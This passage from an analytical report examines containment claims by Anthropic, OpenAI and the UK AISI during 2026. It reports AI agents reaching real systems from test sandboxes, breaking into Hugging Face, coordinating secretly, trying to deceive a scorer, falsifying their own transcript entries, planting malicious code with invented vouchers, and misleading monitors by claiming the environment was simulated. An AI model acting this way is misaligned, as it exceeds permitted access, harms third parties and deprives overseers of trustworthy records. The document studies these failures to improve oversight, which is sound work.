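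The known incidents are also alike. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from one supplier, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic widened the search to find incidents elsewhere, such as in training or in a subagent's log, and those might look quite different.

The scan could have missed an incident at three points. The incident's transcript may not have been among the 481 million, which include "many" evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity but apparently not all of them. The first stage may have detected no sign of internet access, for instance because a program connected in the background and printed nothing. Or Claude may have read the transcript and not recognised the problem. The overall sensitivity is the product of the chances of an incident getting past each point, so if each were 90%, the scan would find 73% of incidents.

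The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, or 98% of the total. Checking a random sample of these would not help much. If Anthropic reviewed a million of them and found no incident, the rate could still be as high as about three per million by the rule of three, or about 1,400 of the 472 million.

A test by Anthropic suggests what might go wrong in the second stage. Anthropic ran one of its routine monitors, also built on a Claude model, on transcripts of the first three incidents. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the incident involving an unreleased research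 model, the monitor probably would not have raised an alarm if the model had not itself mentioned the harm.

The September scan used a different system, and it did find these incidents. Still, the model's own account of events can mislead a reviewer that reads it, and the transcripts most likely to do so are the ones nobody has found yet. Network logs would not have this weakness. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed both transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

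Planted cases, a form of positive control, would measure sensitivity better. People who had no part in designing the scan would write or simulate many kinds of incidents and mix them with the real transcripts. If the scan found 59 out of 59, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 95%, at least for incidents like the planted ones.

The scan's clean result is decent evidence against a large number of further incidents like the known four, but weak evidence against one or two. If the scan's sensitivity really is only 47%, it would miss a single such incident 53% of the time, both of two 28% of the time, and all of five only about 4% of the time. The July search, by comparison, found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, with a lower bound of about 25%. Both figures are too high if other incidents remain undiscovered.

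### What "similar or worse severity" leaves out

Anthropic's claim was "no other cases of similar or worse severity." This is weaker than "no other cases" because it allows for any number of lesser crossings.

The threshold is also hard for outsiders to apply. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* quotes Anthropic as being "less concerned" about the fourth incident than about the others, partly because the model had tried several times to abandon its task before it did any harm. Anthropic was judging the model's conduct, whereas the organisation whose system the model entered would presumably rank the incidents by damage. The claim covers more if "similar" means similar to the mildest of the four incidents than if it means similar to the worst, and a reader can't tell which Anthropic intended.

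A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes some cases below the line. Models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases "significantly less severe" than the earlier incidents and says their real-world impact was minimal.

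In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator acted on it. Whether this counts as a crossing depends on which effects were permitted, and nobody seems to have completed that list. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

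The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to the police department, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 19 days after publishing the result of the large scan. The tip does not contradict that result, because Anthropic regards it as less severe. But it is unclear from the published accounts whether the transcript was not among the 481 million, the scan did not flag it, or the scan flagged it and nobody followed up. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable", which suggests that people outside the company may judge severity differently.

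Using a threshold can be reasonable. With 9.2 million transcripts to review, Anthropic had to put the worst cases first, and a report that listed every stray page request would have made them hard to find. The claim would be much easier to use if Anthropic had defined the severity levels before the scan and published the number of cases at each level, including the low ones.

### No break in Anthropic's own sandboxes

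Between the two counts, Anthropic published a claim about its own test environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August. The company had run automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, it found no example of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach something it was not supposed to reach. It did find misconfigurations that models used, but none that led to an outside system being compromised.

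This is a better containment claim than most, since it names the systems, the boundary and the method of checking. Its scope leaves out several things:

- environments run by outside partners, where all four incidents happened
- internal evaluations that ran outside the sandbox tooling
- older evaluations
- models in training and models that staff use for their daily work

The verbs in Anthropic's claim also determine which failures it covers. In the incidents of 30 July, no model broke a boundary, because the connection was already open. An identical failure inside Anthropic's own tooling would therefore have counted not as a break but as a compromise, which the second half of the claim rules out. Neither half of the claim covers a model that goes through an opening left by mistake, contacts something outside and does no damage. Under an exact criterion of no unpermitted contact, that is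 a crossing, but Anthropic's wording allows any number of them.

The claim does not include the number of runs, so a reader cannot calculate an upper bound. It also provides little evidence about the period before July. Anthropic wrote that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Runs outside that sample were unmeasured until someone reviewed them later.

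Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify, before each evaluation, that the sandbox is isolated as intended. Such a check would probably have caught the misconfiguration in January.

### Revising what the models believed

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed along with the count. In July it wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed those systems were simulated. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By 31 August it was describing two alignment problems alongside the operational one: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. On 9 September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims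 about what Claude believed", since its only basis had been what Claude said.

The later analysis relied on experiments instead of the model's own statements. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In about 1% of its steps during the incident, the model had clearly said that the systems were real. Anthropic also restarted the run from a point just before a harmful decision and altered the evidence. With stronger signs of a real system, the share of restarts in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made the model mostly stop.

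A simple mistake doesn't easily explain these results, but they don't establish what the model believed. Anthropic used other language models to classify most of the outputs and warns that the edited transcripts may not have reproduced the original conditions. It also describes the evidence from the model's internal activity as weak.

In July, Anthropic reported that the unreleased research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be confident. When Anthropic later restarted that run, the model continued its attack in most of the repetitions, so the original stop may just have been luck, which is always possible with a single run.

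An external effect counts as a crossing whatever the model believed, but the model's beliefs affect what needs to be repaired. If the models had merely been misinformed, closing the connection and writing more accurate instructions would fix most of the problem. If they carry on despite good evidence that their targets are real, the next misconfiguration is likely to end the same way. Anthropic still thinks that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, which could be true even if the models do carry on despite such evidence.

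Anthropic had already given lawmakers the first interpretation, in a letter to Congress that called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from that description. The letter is the subject of one of Nathan Calvin's criticisms, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. OpenAI similarly described the model in its own incident at Irregular as "mistaking" a real website for part of the simulation, and that claim would need the same kind of evidence.

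### Speed, completeness and the outside investigation

Anthropic says its search was incomplete and its interpretation overconfident because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It found the three incidents within a day of starting, notified the affected organisations three days after that, and published three days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

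Those organisations clearly gained from the speed, since they could start repairs at once. But Anthropic told them privately before it published, and it also privately told Irregular, which then alerted OpenAI. The case for an early public count therefore has to rest on its use to everyone else. Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their own records, and outsiders could begin asking about the denominator in July instead of September. That seems a good enough reason to publish an incomplete count.

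The need to publish quickly is a weaker excuse for the wording. Anthropic said in July that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the details, but it did not attach that caveat to the count. "At least three incidents in six runs, among the 141,006 we have identified and reviewed so far" would have taken no longer to write, and the fourth incident would not have contradicted it. The claims about belief could have waited, since nobody needed them to secure a system.

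METR (2026) worded a statement about its own tests more carefully. On 31 August it wrote that it had made "an initial scan", that it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and that a more detailed update would follow. This wording makes clear that the result is preliminary, but the statement still lacks a denominator, and "hacking" is another severity threshold.

Anthropic had to correct even the September report within a day. It had written that the research model got into several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried several and got into one. Attempts and successes are easy to confuse in a long transcript, and this correction happened to lower the count.

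METR's investigation of the incidents could provide the outside check that these numbers lack. Before the investigation began, preparing material for it had already led Anthropic to find the missed transcripts. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The Straits Times reported that the agreement runs for eight weeks at first and that the two sides can extend it.

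The eight weeks following the announcement ended in early November, and METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. It has published other work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the Risk Report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change. On 5 November, METR published a longer study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express notes that this study is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

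The count of four incidents in seven runs is therefore still preliminary. METR could test it best by planting its own cases to see whether the scan finds them, and by asking which evaluations are missing from the 481 million transcripts.

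## OpenAI's boundary, refuted and repaired, July to November 2026

OpenAI published its containment claim in the same post that reported the claim's failure. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability on the ExploitGym benchmark. It wrote that such tests "run in a highly isolated environment" where a model could use the network only to install software packages. OpenAI tightened the environment over the summer, but in September a training run crossed the boundary again. By November, the company was making several claims that were more specific.

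No observation can contradict "highly isolated", because OpenAI did not define how much isolation is high. The part about software packages is better because a single connection for any other purpose would refute it. The agents had made many such connections. A week later, OpenAI added that the environment had not given the models "direct Internet access". The word "direct" appears to make that statement true, but the containment claim is still false because the agents had gained access indirectly.

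### New facts and new units

OpenAI called its July findings preliminary. It did not say how many agents were involved or mention that they had been communicating with each other. The 28 July update added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) gives Hugging Face's own count.

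| Count | Unit | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 41 | Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code | OpenAI |
| about 700 | agents in the attack | METR |
| about 1,200 | agents on the message board | METR |
| more than 17,000 | recorded events | Hugging Face |
| more than 70,000 | messages and files on the board | METR |
| about 1.2 million | stored entries that made up those messages and files | METR |

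None of these numbers is a correction of another, although someone who followed the headlines might think the incident had kept growing. The last two cover the same material and differ because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries.

Under the exact criterion, only the first crossing matters. Calculating a rate from the 700 attacking agents would require a denominator, and METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. The agents were also far from independent. One set up the main board, others found it, and they shared what they learned. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Because their behaviour was so closely correlated, the 700 attackers provide little more evidence about a rate than one would.

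The choice of tasks also affected the count. According to OpenAI, the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. A developer who tested the same sandbox with only solvable tasks might have collected a long clean series.

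The August reports did contain new facts:

- Agents had already reached the internet from OpenAI's research runs on 26 May, six weeks before the crossings that led to Hugging Face.
- Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been leaving each other messages since May.
- Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research infrastructure until 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.
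- Some of the agents' records of their own actions were false.

OpenAI also revised its description of the models. On 21 July it referred to a "pre-release model", but a week later it described the same model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. In the July update, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". In August, it reported that a relative of its next model, Astra, had regained administrator access to an internal service on 19 July. Both statements can be true, because the July statement covered only Hugging Face and this relative was not intended for release either. But it would be wrong to conclude from the July statement that no relative of the next model was involved in any of these events.

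The two August reports still differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many already had the answers but believed the scorer would check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do.

### Who noticed what

OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) list a series of earlier signs:

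- **20 April:** Agents wrote a file to a shared internal service, the earliest such case OpenAI later found.
- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
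- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that the service had an unauthorised administrator. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation.

The containment claim was therefore false by 26 May, and people at OpenAI had seen evidence of this within days. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other responders had identified it on 27 June. The instruments had worked on both occasions, but the recorded crossings did not lead OpenAI to decide that the claim no longer held.

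The first repair was the rebuild in early July. On 6 July, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses and failed each time, but an attempt about 35 hours later succeeded. Three failures in three attempts put an upper bound of 63% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, so they were little evidence that the repair had worked.

OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but this was only partly right. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's systems, and the two companies connected the cases on 20 July by comparing evidence. Hugging Face's records already contained the name of an OpenAI server, so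 the companies might have made the connection even without the alert.

OpenAI had a more suitable tool, a set of monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). These monitors did not run on these evaluations. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its highest-risk workloads closely, but it evidently did not count a hacking test with reduced safeguards among them.

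### Six days on site

The outside investigation was quick and unusually open for the industry. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the crossings in May and the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR also did not examine whether the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The report therefore supports the figure of 700 agents but does not verify the number of victims.

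OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

METR planned a single two-day visit and at first worked with a selection of about 285 transcripts. After it pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and eventually provided another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR says the additional material led it to expand and revise its report substantially. If METR had published after the first visit, its counts would have been preliminary in much the same way as Anthropic's July count.

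METR's team of three had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and produced more analysis than the team could check. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have noticed it.

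### What falsified records do to a count

Some agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. The true share is probably higher, because METR's automated search missed several known cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board. All the falsifications METR saw were small tests and easy to recognise, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

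OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict METR, which found false entries in transcripts supplied by OpenAI. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not respond to the statement. The two organisations may mean different things by an intact log. If an agent arranges for a false result to be returned and the logger records it accurately, the log contains a false entry even though nobody altered it.

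In late September, OpenAI recommended that developers keep transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such storage prevents anyone from changing an entry later, but it doesn't reveal whether the entry was false when the logger wrote it. To detect false entries, an investigator needs a second record from a place the agent cannot reach, such as a traffic log outside the sandbox.

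False transcript entries distort a count of crossings less than a count of clean runs. The figure of 700 attackers draws on the message board as well as the transcripts, and Hugging Face has its own logs of the attack. A clean result rests on the transcript alone unless another instrument covered the run, so if the agent could have falsified that transcript, the run is unmeasured. Dropping 7% of the runs would barely change an upper bound, but the agents most likely to falsify a record are the ones with crossings to hide.

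METR notes that the agents' preparations for this kind of falsification were visible in their transcripts. A reviewer could therefore treat a run as measured until those preparations appear and as unmeasured afterwards, provided that nobody had edited the earlier part.

METR also drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board, looked in its records for the action that had written each one, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That estimate is uncertain because the sample was small. If METR found the actions for 92 of the 100 messages, for example, coverage as low as about 86% would still be compatible with the data. The check also cannot detect an agent that never posted. OpenAI had copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained wide access to the systems that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages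 but could not exclude it.

### The repair and the September crossing

On 18 August, OpenAI described its repairs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It had added controls to separate high-risk work from the internet, designed so that compromising one component would not be enough to get out. It now required monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

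ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* dates the next crossing to 20 September, 33 days after the previous one. A research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It contacted an outside chatbot and sent at least 20 queries during the run, the first of which was enough to refute the containment claim.

Most readers would have taken the August post to mean that training runs without permitted internet access could no longer reach the internet, and the crossing showed that this was false. It did not strictly refute everything in the post. OpenAI had written that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, not that it had finished. It had also promised protection against the compromise of a single component, and one could argue that a configuration error is not such a compromise.

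News reports give very different impressions of the response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an alert within 15 minutes and a person on the case three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a run that continued for about two and a half hours. Both rely on OpenAI's own account, and the times fit together:

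| Step | Time after the crossing |
|---|---|
| Monitoring system raises an alert | within 15 minutes |
| A person starts reviewing it | within about 18 minutes |
| Latest time for a pause under OpenAI's August rule | about 45 minutes |
| Staff stop the run by hand | roughly 2.5 hours |

The two and a half hours may have begun at either the crossing or the review, which were at most 18 minutes apart. The third row follows from the August post, which said that responders to the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This alert was real, so if it belonged to the most serious class, the run continued for more than an hour and a half past the deadline.

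NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff apparently assumed that because the run had not stopped automatically, it did not need to be stopped.

### Detecting a crossing and stopping a run

In the September case, the safeguards detected the behavior but failed to stop it. A developer who says "our safeguards caught it" is claiming both detection and stopping, which need different tests.

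The time an agent spends outside the boundary is roughly

t = t_detect + t_decide + t_stop.

In September, t_detect was at most 15 minutes and the other two intervals together took more than two hours, so a faster detector would have made almost no difference.

Stopping is the easier part to test because it requires no crossing. Staff can issue a stop order for a harmless job, time its last output, and repeat this hundreds of times with different types of jobs. They can test the decision to stop with unannounced drills that record whether the people on call stop the run in time. Detection is harder to test because the tester needs realistic crossings that the monitor's designers have not seen, as well as a count of false alarms.

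OpenAI has mainly tested detection by replay, which means running new monitors over records of old incidents. In August it reported that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A later replay, described by Business Today, produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. It is unclear when those 30 minutes begin, because OpenAI's technical report places the first outside contact after the July rebuild about 76 hours before the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's data. They may begin at a later crossing on 9 July.

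A replay is a fair test of whether the monitor recognises this incident, but it is weak evidence about the next one, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Recorded agents also cannot adapt to being watched. In an earlier replay with a different internal model, OpenAI judged all the actions its monitors missed to be of low severity. Someone else might have classified one of them differently, since the model had tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

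The September alert is better evidence than any replay, because nobody arranged the event. But it is one detection out of one known crossing, which gives a lower bound of only 5% on the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor had missed another crossing that month, there might be no record of it, and a detection rate based only on crossings the monitor detected is always 100%.

### How long outsiders waited

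OpenAI's published reports of misbehaviour make it possible to compare when something happened, when the company noticed, and when the public heard.

| Event | Happened | OpenAI noticed | Public heard from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from research runs | 26 May | late May, one team | August |
| Agents gain administrator access to an internal service | 26 June | 5 July | August |
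| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Training run contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | within 15 minutes | late September |

The fastest disclosure followed an event that another company had already made public. The slowest was of the May crossings, which took more than two months to become public even though one team had noticed them almost immediately.

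Delays seem to have become shorter since then, but the table can't establish this because it includes only events that OpenAI has already found and disclosed. A crossing in October that took as long to become public as the one in May would still be unknown in early December. Recent events with long delays are therefore missing from the table, which makes recent delays look short. A fairer comparison would require waiting several months and then counting every event that had come to light from each period.

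Delay also affects how to read assurances made before disclosure. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face intrusion, and that it was still reviewing its records. The statement covered only what OpenAI had found by then, and it did not rule out less severe activity. Anthropic's equivalent statement in September also had a severity threshold.

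### What would refute the November claims

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October after an 11-day pause. On 18 November it set out its new safeguards in one document, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

The claim that frontier training has no live internet access is close to exact, and one confirmed connection from a frontier training run to the live internet would refute it. It does not cover models that employees already use for their work, which may have internet access. It also does not cover every evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". Models in training work with stored copies of web pages instead.

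OpenAI had already found counterexamples to an earlier form of the claim. After July, it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Its red-team agents, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI installed patches and tightened the restrictions. The repaired system needs a new series of tests.

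"No live internet access" can also refer to a policy. An agent that reaches the internet despite the policy does not refute the statement that OpenAI forbids access. A containment claim would have to be that no run actually has live access over a stated period, according to a named log.

OpenAI has teams of its most capable models try to reach the internet, escape the sandbox, or contact agents they should not be able to reach, and it claims that this testing is continual. A period without such tests would refute that claim. The conclusion that containment is adequate is harder to refute, because either test result can count in the programme's favour. If the attackers fail, the boundary appears to hold, and if they succeed, OpenAI closes the gap and the testing appears to work.

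OpenAI could solve this by publicly predicting that its red team will not reach the internet between January and March, stating the minimum number of separate campaigns the team will run, and publishing the result either way. It could also plant gaps in a copy of the environment and report how many the attackers find, which would measure the success rate that Kaur's formula for active tests requires.

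The September crossing is one discouraging observation about that rate. OpenAI had tested its research environments by attacking them by 18 August, yet a model in training later found an opening. Either the testers missed it, it appeared after they looked, or they had not tested that part. OpenAI's emphasis on continual testing makes sense if the opening appeared later, but would not help much if the testers missed it. Having models test a boundary meant to contain related models also carries some risk. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it about other agents, and the same doubt applies to a red-team model that reports finding nothing.

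On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the software refuses the job's further requests. There is a delay because the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking every request.

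OpenAI gives 35 seconds as a maximum, so one job that produces output 36 seconds after the order to stop would refute the claim. A series of 299 stops would fit into an afternoon. If the stops were independent and all finished in time, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such stops take longer. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has released neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has used the system.

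The clock starts when Control Room receives the order. In September, that would have been only after staff had decided to stop the run, so the new system would have shortened t_stop but not necessarily t_decide. OpenAI's monitors can now send the order themselves, which could remove the human delay where staff allow it.

The claim also covers the model's output, not its effects. As CIOL points out, the underlying research process may keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. The process gets no further answers from the model, but a program the agent already started could presumably still finish sending a file. Liu and colleagues found this gap between withdrawing a permission and the last change to a database. To claim that no external effects occur after 35 seconds, OpenAI would have to count effects at the boundary.

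The halt works only for models that run under Control Room. If the service fails, it refuses all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on frontier models in early November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system. Those checks matter as much as the 35-second halt time, because an unregistered model could run indefinitely without any job exceeding the limit.

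A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A single job without one would refute the claim that all such jobs have one, but only OpenAI can check its records for such a job.

OpenAI says it judges at each stage whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access. Nobody can show that this judgement was mistaken unless the safety case specifies which crossing, missed alert or late stop would lead to approval being withdrawn. In September, The Indian Express quoted OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

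OpenAI also argues that several layers of protection make it less dependent on any one of them. That is sensible engineering, but it can make the overall claim harder to refute. If an agent crosses the boundary and a monitor catches it, OpenAI can say that the layers worked as intended. The sandbox still failed, so a safety case that relied on it needs revision even if the monitor and the halt both worked.

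## Two UK AI Security Institute tests: permitted internet access and information leaks

OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their models off the open internet during the tests that went wrong. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, and in July 2026 some of them used it against people uninvolved in the test. Three months earlier, AISI had described another experiment in which an agent with very restricted network access worked out who was testing it. In either case, someone could defend the statement "the agent was contained", but it would leave out what went wrong.

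### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The July test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into and search for a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, apart from its other systems, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

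| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but thought several cases had come close to causing it.

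No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's own systems, so the tests do not refute the claim that no agent escaped its virtual machine. The first of the 19 actions did refute the claim that the agents caused no unpermitted effects outside the exercise. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's statement that the internet access was "not due to sandbox escape", was surprised that the agents had run without any network sandbox. Both descriptions are fair, because the barrier protected AISI from the agents but did not protect anyone else.

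Ten runs in 122 is not a usable rate. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, the GPT-5.6 Sol run used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Babcock and colleagues wanted a full reset between tests, but resetting a virtual machine does not remove what earlier agents left on the internet.

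AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Internet access was allowed, so outgoing traffic alone would not have raised an alarm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. While the agent was still working, a member of the public had openly warned that the code was malicious. After stopping the runs, AISI searched all 122 of them with automated scans and expert reading, and began auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour. The count of 19 is therefore preliminary and covers only this evaluation.

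### How the scope decides the count

When agents are allowed internet access, counting every outside contact as a crossing would include every tool they download, so someone has to decide which contacts were acceptable. AISI intended the boundary to be the edge of the simulated range, but it did not state all of that boundary to the agents. The task prompt, as OpenAI describes it, named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not cover how they could use the internet. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes AISI's admission that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what was prohibited on the internet.

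AISI classified the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range, and because the task did not require them. The second condition keeps ordinary downloads out of the count, but it is open to argument. An agent seldom needs one particular tool, so a strict assessor could add many downloads to the 19. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the scope, so going outside would have looked necessary. AISI's classification seems right, but another assessor could not have derived it from the prompt.

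The total also depends on where one action ends and the next begins. One of the two GPT-5.6 Sol actions includes both using somebody else's credential and registering new accounts at outside companies. Another assessor might have counted three or four actions there. The number of affected runs depends less on this choice.

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), defined effects outside the scope more explicitly. It put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how far each went towards attacking an uninvolved third party. It divided the attack into five stages and counted creating a fake identity and all later stages as effects outside the scope, but not the first two stages, which begin with investigating the third party. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried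 to deliver malicious code in only 8%, so the same recordings support either figure, depending on the definition. (Most of its runs ended early because they reached a length limit, which may explain part of the gap.) All eight models often investigated a third party, so none would have had a low count if the scope had prohibited that as well.

### Actions the scope does not mention

Nobody can list everything an agent must not do. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer it had targeted was a real person, it occasionally argued that he must be part of the exercise because the list of excluded targets did not mention him. They classed this argument as invalid, since nobody would think of putting an unrelated stranger on such a list. An assessor could make the same mistake by counting only the listed exclusions, in which case the attack on the open-source project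 would probably not be a violation.

A list of permitted effects avoids this, because anything missing from it is a crossing. In AISI's case, the list might have allowed agents to download software from named sites. Registering an account, posting a comment and sending a message would then all have been crossings, without anyone having to foresee them. Some trivial effects would also count as crossings, like the crawler's visits to a public web page in Moutesidis's study. A tester can deal with these by reporting separate counts for crossings that broke an express prohibition and crossings the scope did not mention.

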